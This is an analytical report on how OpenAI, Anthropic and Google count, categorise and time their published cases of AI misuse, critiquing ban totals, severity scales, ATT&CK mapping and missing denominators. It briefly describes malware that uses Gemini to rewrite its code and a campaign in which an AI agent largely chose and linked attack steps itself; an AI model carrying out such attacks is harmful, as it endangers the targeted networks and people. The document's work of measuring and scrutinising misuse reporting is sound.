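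Counts of abuse reports have a different weakness, which is that the senders may be lying. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it happened, X's count of reports received would include thousands from a single campaign in which the senders, not Hui, were abusing the service.

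### How three developers sort their cases

OpenAI mostly reports named operations, each labelled by type of misuse. Its February 2026 report has seven: two scams, four covert influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting", in which probable Chinese operatives drafted emails offering American officials and analysts paid consulting work. None is labelled as hacking, although OpenAI's June 2025 report included cyber threats among its ten cases and its October report also covered cyber operations. One February case is called "Cyber Special Operations", but that is the Chinese user's own term for propaganda and harassment, and OpenAI classed the case as covert influence.

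OpenAI seldom says how many accounts a case involved. In February it wrote of "a cluster", "a small set" or "a number of" accounts, and gave an exact total only for the two cases that each involved a single ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) doesn't even give the number of networks it describes from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and readers can't count them because some of the Cambodian examples may overlap.

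Anthropic sorts its cases into seven harm areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. These areas differ in what counts as a case. The fraud case is an outright deception, while the five biological cases concern working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Their research could have helped make medicines or weapons, and they had accessed Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The same research done in a permitted country might never have been counted as a case.

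Google Threat Intelligence Group organises much of its material by the stage of an attack, such as researching targets, phishing or writing malicious software. Within each stage it describes the activity of particular groups, most of them state-backed. The same group can therefore appear more than once, as the Iranian group APT42 does under phishing and software development in the February 2026 tracker. Google also counts families of malware. One of them, HONESTCUE, uses Gemini to write part of its code while running, but Google could not connect it to any known group.

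Because Google draws on a mixture of sources, its reports also include cases with no known link to Gemini. The May 2026 tracker, for example, covers a pro-Russian campaign that impersonated journalists in videos, probably using AI-cloned voices. Google found the videos by monitoring the open internet and did not name the model used to make them. OpenAI and Anthropic usually start from activity on their own services, so they would probably miss such a case.

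The following table compares the headings in OpenAI's February 2026 report, Anthropic's September 2026 report and Google's trackers of February and May 2026. It includes OpenAI's 2025 headings where they differ.

| Type of misuse | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading |
| Scams and fraud | Own heading | Own heading | No heading, but covers phishing |
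| Hacking | In 2025 but not February 2026 | Own heading | Most of each tracker, divided by attack stage |
| Recruiting officials or informants | "Virtual targeting" | Under surveillance | Under phishing |
| Surveillance | No heading in February 2026 | Own heading | No heading |
| Deceptive employment schemes | In June 2025 | No heading | No heading |
| Malware that uses an AI model | No heading | No heading | Own heading |
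| Stolen or disguised access to models | No heading | Under hacking | Own heading in May 2026 |
| Distillation | No heading, but raised with Congress | Own heading, first reported in February 2026 | Own heading in February 2026, not a main topic in May |
| Biological misuse | No heading | Own heading, new in September 2026 | No heading |
| Conventional weapons | No heading | Own heading, new in September 2026 | No heading |

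Covert influence is the only category with its own heading in all of these 2026 reports. Only Anthropic has headings for biological misuse and conventional weapons. OpenAI and Google may still have found such cases and either not published them or reported them under another heading.

Companies can also file similar events under different headings. OpenAI and Anthropic both caught people linked to Chinese security agencies who were targeting "Teacher Li", a dissident who shares news of protests in China. OpenAI's user described harassing him online, and OpenAI filed the case under covert influence. Anthropic's users were monitoring his account, among many others, and Anthropic filed the case under surveillance. Each choice is reasonable, but a reader comparing the companies' surveillance cases would find only Anthropic's.

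Conversely, the same heading can cover different events. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a distillation attack as the systematic use of legitimate access to extract information for training another model. Anthropic reserves "illicit distillation" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale, which it says usually depend on fraud. A researcher's attempt to copy a model's reasoning through one properly registered account would fit Google's definition but not Anthropic's. This may partly explain why Google found companies and researchers around the world carrying out distillation attacks, while Anthropic named only Chinese labs.

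### The impact scale for influence operations

OpenAI rates influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. Anthropic now uses it too, so it is the closest thing the developers have to a shared measure of severity. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform. Higher categories cover content that spreads to more communities and platforms, and Category Four is the first to include mainstream media.

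OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) provides one of the ratings below. The campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts whose website was mostly copied articles.

| Operation | Rated by | Category | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Anthropic | One | No sign that it reached real people |
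| French agency's fake news sites | Anthropic | Two | Little engagement |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Anthropic | Three | Videos on several platforms, no evidence of a wider audience |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Low Three | Telegram channels with mostly 10,000–20,000 followers |
| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar | OpenAI | High Three | One post with over 150,000 views |
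| "Trolling Stone", defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI | Low Four | Few reactions on Facebook, but articles in regional news outlets |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Four | Daily FM broadcasts |

The scale measures how content spreads, so a higher rating does not necessarily mean a larger audience. "Trolling Stone" outranks "Fish Food" because it got articles into news outlets, even though its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. An average of the ratings would therefore be a poor measure of how many people the operations reached.

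The companies also seem to apply the scale differently. OpenAI justified the Burke Institute's Category Three rating partly by "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation the same rating without any evidence that it had reached people beyond the channels that carried it. Under OpenAI's reading, the operation might have been rated Category Two.

The other types of misuse have no common scale. OpenAI warns that its evidence on scams is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons, because much of it comes from what the scammers typed. In one romance scam, the scammers' messages suggested they were making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

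### When a new category looks like a new threat

Suppose a developer reports 20 hacking cases in one year, four of which involve software for weapons. The next year it finds the same amount and mix of misuse, but puts the weapons cases in a separate category. Its hacking cases fall from 20 to 16 and its weapons cases rise from zero to four. A reader could conclude that hacking had declined and weapons-related misuse had begun, although only the categories had changed. The new category creates a series break in both counts, so neither can be compared directly with the previous year's.

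A new reporting category can also lead a company to find more cases, because a company that has decided to report on a subject will probably search harder for it. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have been useful for weapons. Many might have gone unnoticed without such a search.

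Anthropic described conventional weapons as a new category of misuse that it had identified since November 2025, and published six cases. Some of the apparent increase may well be real, since the Russian drone project began only in May 2026 and Anthropic's tests show models steadily improving at simulated weapons tasks. But Anthropic also introduced new software to detect weapons work, and it published no count of weapons cases from earlier years, so the six cases show that this misuse exists but not how fast it is growing.

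Distillation is a clearer example of a reporting category that appeared after the activity had begun. Google and Anthropic both published accounts of it in February 2026, but Google Threat Intelligence Group had observed attempts during 2025, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI had been drawing attention to the practice since early 2025. The timing of the February accounts could therefore be mistaken for a sudden outbreak.

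A category's disappearance can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's February 2026 report contained no case labelled as hacking, but in the same month Google described hackers backed by China, Iran and North Korea using Gemini. It is much more likely that OpenAI chose other cases for that report than that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT.

### One fraud ring in three sets of reports

An invented example shows how these differences combine. A ring of fraudsters sells shares in a fake investment firm. It uses 25 ChatGPT accounts and 15 Claude accounts to write 15,000 messages to possible victims and to run 12 fake news sites that praise the firm and smear the officials investigating it. The ring can be counted as one actor, 40 accounts or 15,000 messages.

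| Developer | Probable form | Possible headings | Figures a reader might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A named operation | Scam or covert influence | "A cluster of accounts", with a Breakout rating only if filed under influence |
| Anthropic | A GTG number | Scams and fraud or influence operations | 15 accounts and 12 sites, plus 15 bans in the half-yearly total |
| Google | An example within a longer discussion | Phishing or information operations | No accounts, because the ring did not use Gemini |

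Google would include the ring only if it came across the case some other way, for example because a victim had hired Mandiant. Leaving Google aside, a reader who added up OpenAI's and Anthropic's published operations could get any of these results:

| What the two developers do | Operations counted |
|---|---|
| Both ban the accounts without investigating further | 0 |
| Both investigate, but only one publishes | 1 |
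| Both publish the ring as one operation | 2 |
| Both publish, and each treats the scam and the news sites as separate operations | 4 |

The correct answer is one in every row. In the first row, the ring's accounts would still count toward Anthropic's total bans, but nothing in that total would connect them to each other or to fraud. Something like this probably happens often. In its account of the fake dating apps, Anthropic wrote that it often disrupts accounts tied to Chinese proxy networks through its general enforcement against account abuse.

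Adding up different companies' cases could also count the same operation twice. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform, apparently after an earlier ban. If OpenAI includes that person's network in its own total, the network would be counted twice in a combined total. A careful reader could notice this overlap because Anthropic acknowledged the tip. The dating-app studio used models from several developers, with Claude writing the conversations and other models handling images and suggested replies, so each developer could truthfully report that it had disrupted the studio.

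Accounts are easier to add across companies than operations, because each account belongs to only one developer. In the invented example, 25 plus 15 gives the correct total of 40, if OpenAI publishes its number. But a reader still couldn't tell from the total whether the accounts belonged to one ring of 40 or to 40 separate fraudsters.

### ATT&CK as a common language

Hacking already has a shared vocabulary in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied it to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse.

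The catalogue has several levels. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. A technique is a way of achieving it and has an identification number, such as T1566 for phishing. Some techniques divide further. For example, developing malware (T1587.001) is one form of developing capabilities (T1587). Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques in each summary and matched them to the numbers in version 18 of the catalogue.

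If other developers did the same, readers could compare what hackers use each company's models for. One company might write about "social engineering" and another about "rapport-building", but both could tag a phishing email as T1566. The change would be fairly easy for Google, which already maps several groups' use of Gemini onto the stages of an attack. Citing the version also lets readers see when the catalogue has changed.

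ATT&CK does not standardise the unit of count. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so one person with 29 accounts could be counted as 29 actors. They also call the 482 categories they matched both "sub-techniques" and "techniques", which are different levels of the catalogue. ATT&CK also does not determine which cases a company includes. Anthropic chose these accounts because it knew enough about them to identify their techniques.

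The same code can also stand for different evidence. A security firm that records T1021, the use of remote services, after investigating a break-in may have found traces of the attackers logging in to the victim's machines. An AI developer might record the same code because a customer asked for help with such a login, though the login may never have worked. To make the two records comparable, the developer would have to state whether it had seen a request, an attempt or a successful attack.

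ATT&CK does not yet have entries for some of the most important AI-assisted behaviour. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of actors that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk. It differed from them in using an AI agent that chose and linked the steps of the attack largely by itself, which ATT&CK does not record. Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE and, in the meantime, distinguishes such actors with its own risk score from 0 to 100. Other companies could not easily reproduce the score, because it depends partly on Anthropic's safety software and on Claude's assessment of each actor's skill.

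Much misuse falls outside ATT&CK because it describes attacks on computer systems. Of Anthropic's seven harm areas, only cyber operations fit it well. Some surveillance cases fit in part, such as one in which an Iranian actor used Claude to build software that recorded victims' keystrokes. ATT&CK is of little use for describing how someone guides a rocket, redesigns a toxin or fakes grassroots support for a minister. It could describe the invented fraud ring's phishing emails, but not what the ring's news sites claimed or whether anyone believed them. It does not cover product harm at all, because such harm can occur without an attacker.

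## Missing baselines and denominators

If every developer counted misuse in accounts and described hacking in the vocabulary of ATT&CK, readers could add the counts together. They would still need a denominator (a total to divide the count by) to judge how risky a product is, and a baseline (an earlier or normal level to compare the count with) to judge whether it is becoming riskier.

A developer that bans 10,000 of its 10 million accounts has banned one in 1,000. Another that bans 2,000 of its 100,000 accounts has banned one in 50, so its rate is 20 times higher although its count is a fifth as large. Comparing a count with a baseline from an earlier year also requires a denominator. If the first developer banned 5,000 accounts the year before, its bans have doubled, but if it had only five million accounts that year, its rate hasn't changed.

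### Anthropic's half-yearly figures

Every six months, Anthropic publishes on its Transparency Hub the number of accounts it banned, the number of appeals it received from banned users, and the number of appeals that succeeded, which it calls overturns. The last two columns of the following table are calculated from its rounded totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturns | Share of appeals upheld | Overturns per 1,000 bans |
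|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, from about 7,900 a day to about 63,000 a day.

The size of the increase depends on the baseline. Bans rose more than 16-fold compared with the same months of 2025, and about tenfold compared with the first period. Bans had fallen by 37% between the first two periods, and Anthropic did not explain why. The four figures vary too much to establish a normal level, and if the first half of 2025 had unusually few bans, a comparison with it exaggerates the later rise.

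Anthropic does not publish a number of users alongside its bans, and it would have to choose which number to publish. With invented denominators, 11.4 million bans would be 5.7% of 200 million active accounts, but 22.8% of 50 million new registrations in the same half-year. The first rate is closer to the share of users who lose access, and the second to the share of new accounts that are abusive. The second would be more informative if software registered many of the banned accounts and Anthropic closed them before they sent a prompt.

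### Possible causes of the eightfold rise

The rise has at least six possible explanations. More people may have used Claude, or a larger share of them may have misused it. Anthropic may have detected more of the misuse, or banned more people by mistake. It may have acted against more users in places where it does not offer Claude. And people who lost one account may have opened others and lost those too.

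Several moderate changes could together cause a large rise in bans, because their effects multiply. Suppose the number of users doubled, Anthropic detected twice as large a share of misuse, and each banned person went through twice as many accounts. Bans would rise eightfold (2 × 2 × 2) even if the share of people misusing Claude stayed the same.

| Possible cause | What a reader would need to check it | What Anthropic publishes with the bans |
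|---|---|---|
| More users | Active accounts or registrations in each period | Nothing |
| More misuse per user | Violations found by an unchanged method | Nothing |
| Stricter detection | The number of bans that the old methods alone would have produced | Nothing |
| Faultier detection | The share of all bans that were mistaken | Appeals and overturns |
| Regional enforcement | Bans broken down by the rule violated | The name of the rule, but no count |
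| Repeat sign-ups | The number of people or groups behind the accounts | Nothing |

Faultier detection is the only one of these explanations that can be partly separated from the others. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled, which suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes. It could also mean that Anthropic reviewed appeals more generously, or that different kinds of users appealed. Anthropic may also have received some appeals in one period and granted them in a later one.

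Even so, mistakes probably don't explain most of the rise. In the first half of 2026, users didn't appeal about 11 million of the 11.4 million bans. Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts if all the unappealed bans were correct, and about 1.2 million if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The higher figure would still leave 10.2 million correct bans, about seven times the 1.4 million that the same calculation gives for the previous half-year. This conclusion would be wrong only if wrongly banned users were much less likely to appeal than fraudsters. That seems unlikely, since a fraudster can often just open another account.

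Readers have to look to other sources for the other causes, and those sources don't give numbers of accounts. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes greater efforts by Anthropic to stop access from China, including checking signs such as the time zone on a user's computer and targeting "transfer stations" that relay requests through accounts overseas. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), a copy of an Anthropic help page, shows that the company was introducing identity checks for some uses of Claude in April 2026, in the middle of the period with the most bans. These checks could increase bans by exposing false identities, or reduce them by making it harder to sign up again.

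Repeat sign-ups could greatly increase the number of bans. A single reseller that registered 10,000 accounts a day and had them all banned would add 1.8 million bans in half a year, more than Anthropic's total for the second half of 2025. There is no evidence that one reseller did this, but the total alone can't rule it out.

### Changes in what Anthropic counts

The totals also contain possible series breaks, which show up in the wording of successive versions of the Transparency Hub.

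| Version | Period covered | Rules whose violation can lead to a ban | Unit of the child-safety total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | July–December 2024 | "our Usage Policy" | "pieces of content" |
| 7 August 2025 | January–June 2025 | "our Usage Policy" | "pieces of content" |
| 29 January 2026 | July–December 2025 | "our policies, including our Usage Policy", terms of service and "Supported Region Policy" | "pieces of content" |
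| 23 July 2026 | January–June 2026 | Same as in January | "reports submitted" |

In Anthropic's first version, a user could lose access for violating the Usage Policy, which covers harmful uses such as fraud and hacking. In January 2026 Anthropic added violations of its consumer and commercial terms of service, and of its rules on where people may use Claude, as grounds for losing access. Someone who writes ordinary business letters with Claude from an unsupported country breaks the regional rule without harming anybody.

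Companies can also ban accounts for terms-of-service violations that have little to do with harm. In early 2026 Anthropic was trying to block OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent made by an outside developer. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that developers paying $100 to $200 a month had lost access in January, and quoted a customer who complained of being banned for building an app to track usage. If Anthropic's total includes these bans, each is counted the same as a ban for hacking.

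The new wording does not explain the eightfold rise by itself, because it applies to both of the last two periods. It first appeared with the figures for the second half of 2025, when bans roughly doubled from 690,000 to 1.45 million, and it may explain part of that smaller increase. Or Anthropic may have been banning people under the additional rules since 2024 and only mentioned them later, in which case the count has no break. Outsiders can't tell which happened without a breakdown by rule. They also can't rule out that Anthropic added the regional rule in one period and enforced it much harder in the next.

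The unit changes more clearly in the last column of the table, which covers Anthropic's notifications about child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. Anthropic gave a total of 5,005 "pieces of content" for the second half of 2025 and 15,079 "reports submitted" for the first half of 2026. The total tripled if each report contains one piece of content, but it rose ninefold if the average report contains three, because the earlier total would then be equivalent to about 1,670 reports.

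The figures for the second half of 2026 are also likely to be hard to compare with earlier ones. In August and September, Anthropic expanded its systems for detecting violations. In October, it introduced a usage policy aimed at people who repeatedly abuse Claude, according to *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026). Bans could therefore rise again even if users' behavior doesn't change.

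Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) can't fill these gaps. It covers May to December 2025, which overlaps with two of the half-yearly periods but matches neither. It also leaves out people who use Claude through other products, as many programmers and businesses do.

### A rate based on revenue

Anthropic has published one figure with a denominator. In the filing for its share offering, it estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whose use broke its rules. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the estimate covers revenue recorded before Anthropic restricted or closed those customers' accounts.

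This rate shows that rule-breaking was a noticeable part of the business, which readers can't tell from the count of 11.4 million bans. But rule-breakers' share of revenue can be very different from their share of accounts. Suppose a developer has 950,000 ordinary customers who each pay $20 a month, and 100 rule-breaking resellers who each pay $10,000 a month. The resellers provide 5% of its revenue but hold about 0.01% of its accounts. Free accounts can make the share of accounts the larger one. If the developer also bans a million free accounts that software registered automatically, more than half of all its accounts break the rules, but they still provide 5% of its revenue.

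The two figures can't be combined either, because the revenue estimate runs to September and the ban count to June. The estimate also depends on detection, and Anthropic warned that it may change as the company finds violations it had missed. Anthropic also warned investors that some users may return through replacement accounts, but gave no number for these repeat sign-ups.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

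A percentage can mislead even when its denominator is known, if the denominator is a selected group. The June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues, which mapped 832 accounts onto ATT&CK, is an example.

The 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators identified them. They were the ones with enough detail to study. Of the 832, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network.

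Including only accounts with enough detail to study could have inflated the share that developed malware. A user who writes malware with Claude leaves code in the conversation, while one who asks for help with a suspicious email may leave very little. Suppose Anthropic bans 1,000 accounts for hacking, 400 of which developed malware. If half of those 400 leave enough detail to study, but only a sixth of the other 600 do, the sample contains 200 accounts that developed malware and 100 that did not. Accounts that developed malware then make up two-thirds of the sample but only 40% of the bans. The bias could also run the other way. Readers cannot tell from the study, because Anthropic has not published the total number of accounts it banned for hacking.

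The 832 accounts in the sample are at most about 0.06% of those Anthropic banned during the study period, which includes the whole second half of 2025, when it banned 1.45 million accounts. The true share is lower because the period also includes several months on either side. If bans were spread evenly through the other two half-years, the share is about 0.01%. A random sample of 832 accounts could still support estimates about millions, but these accounts were not chosen at random.

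Blockchain.News' *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (2026) gives the correct numbers in the article, 560 out of 832, but its headline misstates the result in two ways. It refers to banned accounts in general instead of the selected accounts, and to cyberattacks instead of developing malware. Anthropic had banned all 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity, so the share linked to such activity was 100% by design. A reader who applied the headline's percentage to all accounts banned in the second half of 2025 would conclude that nearly a million accounts had taken part in cyberattacks.

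Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) says that the accounts it covers are "just a subset" of those the company banned. In September, Anthropic similarly wrote that its case studies "aren't typical misuse" but its most notable and novel cases. These warnings are useful but easy to lose when somebody shortens the findings to a headline.

### The rise in riskier actors

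Guru and colleagues also found that the share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. The score is the sum of points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

This result does have a baseline, since it compares two halves of one study. But a rising share doesn't show that the number of dangerous actors rose. If 521 of the 832 accounts came from the first half and 311 from the second, each half would contain about 175 actors of medium or higher risk, and the share would have risen only because there were fewer low-risk actors. Guru and colleagues' first key finding, that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, may well be true, but the percentages they cite can't establish it.

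A small shift in scores can also change a percentage substantially when many accounts are close to the cut-off. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 30 and 60, and medium risk begins at 50. A third of accounts are then at medium risk. If every score rises by seven points, the share rises to 57%.

The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. If Anthropic's investigators got better at recognising the later stages of an attack, they would have found more high-risk users and had more evidence for scoring them.

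Some evidence suggests that behaviour did change. Between the two halves, the use of AI to discover accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. These shifts are consistent with attackers using AI deeper inside their victims' networks. The median number of techniques per actor stayed at 16, so the increase in risk did not come simply from longer lists of techniques. But these figures come from the same selected accounts, and the shifts are much smaller than the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier actors.

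Anthropic's September case studies of attacks run largely by AI agents make a real increase more believable, but they can't measure it. Measuring it would require Anthropic to publish at least how many accounts it banned for hacking in each half of the study, how many of those it scored, and whether its detection methods had changed.

### OpenAI's scam ratio

In October 2025 Nimmo and colleagues estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than to carry them out. Comparing protective with harmful use of the same product can make up for a missing denominator only if both figures are counts of the same thing, and OpenAI described them in several ways within about two weeks.

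The estimate apparently came from Jack Stubbs, an OpenAI investigator. It appeared in late September in an OpenAI newsletter, *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*. Stubbs then presented it at an online event on 1 October, and OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025) includes a transcript. Two days later the company published a summary of the event, Dreazen's *Event Recap* (2025).

| Source | Protective side | Harmful side | Ratio |
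|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | People protecting themselves | Attempts by scammers | 3 to 1 |
| Stubbs, first version | Scam-detection interactions | Interactions with scammers | Up to 3 to 1 |
| Stubbs, "in more accessible terms" | People protecting themselves | Attempts by scammers | 3 to 1 |
| Event summary | Scam-detection interactions | Attempts by scammers | 3 to 1 |
| Threat report | Uses to identify scams | Uses for scams | Up to 3 to 1 |

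These comparisons can give very different results. Suppose five million people each send ChatGPT three messages to check for scams, while 50,000 scammers each send it 100 messages. There are then 15 million protective messages and five million harmful ones, a ratio of three to one. The ratio of people checking for scams to scammers' messages is one to one, and the ratio of people checking for scams to scammers is 100 to one. Stubbs's more accessible version is therefore a different claim, equivalent to the first only if each person has one interaction.

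Some versions also omitted the words "up to". The phrase suggests that OpenAI had a range of estimates and published the top of it. If the range was 1.5 to three, for example, "up to three" would be accurate, but a plain "three" would give only the most favourable figure.

OpenAI published a count only for protective use. According to the newsletter, scam checks account for around 15 million messages a month worldwide. If the ratio also compares messages, a ratio of three implies about five million messages a month used for scams, and any lower ratio implies more. That would be a striking number in a threat report, but readers can't be sure of it because OpenAI did not say whether the ratio was based on those 15 million messages.

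OpenAI's later web version of the scam case study repeats the estimate without adding a method. OpenAI left out several things that a reader would need:

- the number of scam-related uses, and the lower end of the estimate
- the definition of a scam check and of a use for scams
- the dates and the share of ChatGPT's traffic that it examined
- how many cases its method missed or misclassified on each side

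Stubbs said only that the analysis had taken place over the previous couple of weeks.

The definition matters because much of what scammers ask for looks innocent. Nimmo and colleagues describe a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. The centre adds much more to OpenAI's count of scam uses if OpenAI includes those requests than if it includes only messages written to victims. Most of the scammers' requests were for simple tasks such as translation, which investigators can recognise as part of a scam only once they know who is asking.

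Even an accurate ratio of uses would not compare harm done with harm prevented. One operation in the October report used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers. Suppose one such message reaches 10,000 people, three of whom ask ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT has then helped to spot the scam three times and to run it once, a ratio of three to one, although the other 9,997 recipients did not ask. If the scammers send it to 100,000 people and the same proportion ask, the ratio rises to 30 to one.

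## Irregular timing and changing formats

To measure a trend in misuse, a reader has to give each case a date, and a case has at least four: when the misuse happened, when the developer noticed it, when it banned the accounts, and when it told the public. Reporting lag is the time between an event and its publication, and it is the sum of three delays:

lag = (detection − event) + (ban − detection) + (publication − ban)

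A long lag may therefore mean that the developer was slow to notice, slow to act or slow to publish. The following table shows the lag for each case, counted from the earliest date the developer gave.

| Case | Earliest date given | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to rewrite its own code with Gemini | Google identified it in early June 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 5 months |
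| Chinese accounts criticising American tariffs | Posts from around October 2025 | 10 June 2026 | 8 months |
| Distillation of OpenAI's models | Activity in the first week of July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 12–13 weeks |
| Iranian operators posing as journalists | First article in July 2025 | 8 October 2026 | 14–15 months |

These lags are not comparable. Google Threat Intelligence Group dated PROMPTFLUX from its detection, so the five months exclude any time the malware went unnoticed. The other three lags start with the misuse itself. The tariff case comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, and its timing from The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked bots used ChatGPT to attack US data centers*. The distillation case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

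The lag also depends on which event it is measured from. According to Antoniuk, the Iranian operation's latest article appeared in October 2026, so the lag from that article was about a week at most.

Even the start date of an operation can be uncertain. OpenAI reported that the website of the International Burke Institute, the Russian-promoted "expert community", dated from February 2025 and that sampled articles dated from September 2025 onwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found nothing on archived copies of the site from before October 2025.

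When developers leave out dates, others may fill them in wrongly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), dated 31 July, puts the disruption of a Cambodian scam network "earlier this year", so the post could have come anywhere from days to seven months after the disruption. The security company Aviatrix wrote that OpenAI had identified and dismantled the network in August, but OpenAI had already published the case by then.

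### The publication calendar

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024. The next two were *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) and *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). The table below lists these and the later reports. The gap between two reports is approximate where the table gives only a month for one of them.

| OpenAI report | Contents | Period given | Gap since previous report |
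|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2024 | Influence operations | Last three months | 3–4 months |
| October 2024 | Several types of misuse | Since the start of the year | 4–5 months |
| 21 February 2025 | Several types of misuse | None | About 4 months |
| 5 June 2025 | Ten cases | Three months since the last report | 104 days |
| 7 October 2025 | Several types of misuse | Past quarter | 124 days |
| 25 February 2026 | Seven cases | None | 141 days |
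| 10 June 2026 | Two Chinese influence operations | None | 105 days |
| 31 July 2026 | One Cambodian scam network | "Earlier this year" | 51 days |
| 25 August 2026 | One Russian influence operation | "Recently" | 25 days |
| 30 September 2026 | One distillation campaign | Since early July | 36 days |
| 8 October 2026 | Two "false front" operations | Iranian articles from July 2025 to October 2026 | 8 days |

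Google's series began in January 2025 and Anthropic's in March 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) gives the exact date of Anthropic's latest report.

| Later reports | Period given | Gap since previous report |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 5 November 2025 | Developments "within the last year" | 9–10 months |
| Google, 12 February 2026 | Final quarter of 2025 | 99 days |
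| Google, 11 May 2026 | Since the February report | 88 days |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | "Several recent examples" | About 5 months |
| Anthropic, 13 November 2025 | One campaign, detected in mid-September | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, 10 September 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 | 301 days |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's main page also features an undated tracker called "From Prompting to Autonomy". It is probably newer than the May report.

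The periods covered by a developer's successive reports can leave gaps or overlap. Google's February 2026 report stops at the end of December and its May report starts on 12 February, so neither covers the 42 days in between. Google's November 2025 report came out five weeks into the final quarter, which the February report also covers, so a case from October 2025 could properly appear in both. OpenAI's October 2025 report covered "the past quarter", although four months had passed since its previous report.

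Anthropic described the period covered by its September 2026 report in three ways. It gave the dates as December 2025 to August 2026, which is nine calendar months, but opened the report with "the past eight months" and introduced the hacking cases with "the past six months". Dividing the number of hacking cases by six instead of nine gives a monthly rate 50% higher.

### Counting by publication date

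Suppose a developer disrupts four operations every month and publishes all of them in reports each February, June and October. A count by publication date would show 16 operations in each of those months and none in the other nine because of the publication schedule, even though the amount of misuse never changed.

The same thing happens with real reports. Google's findings from the final quarter of 2025 came out in February 2026, so a count by year of publication would put them all in the wrong year. Anthropic issued no report in its main series during the first half of 2026, so a chart of its threat reports would make those six months look quiet, even though its account bans rose almost eightfold in that period.

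Sorting cases by the date of the misuse would avoid this problem but undercount misuse in the most recent months. If a developer publishes half of its cases within three months of the misuse and the rest within nine, a reader in December will have seen only about half of the cases from September. Misuse will appear to have fallen recently even if it has been constant.

### OpenAI's move to single cases

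In 2026 OpenAI shifted from compilations of different kinds of misuse to shorter publications on one or two operations. Its last known compilation came out in February. OpenAI titled the June publication "June 2026 Threat Report", as if it belonged to the same series, but it covered only two clusters of accounts, both used in attempts to influence American debates on technology. The next three posts described one operation each.

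It is too early to say that OpenAI has stopped publishing compilations. The May 2024 report also covered only one type of misuse, and OpenAI published more compilations after it. But if it has published none since February 2026, the gap had reached 283 days by 5 December, twice the longest earlier gap between its reports.

OpenAI's February compilation contained seven cases. From June to October 2026, the company published another seven cases in five publications. The change of format therefore produced a fivefold increase in the number of reports with no increase in the number of cases. The pace of published cases fell from about 1.5 every 30 days to about 0.9, because the compilation came 141 days after its predecessor and the next seven cases took 225 days to appear.

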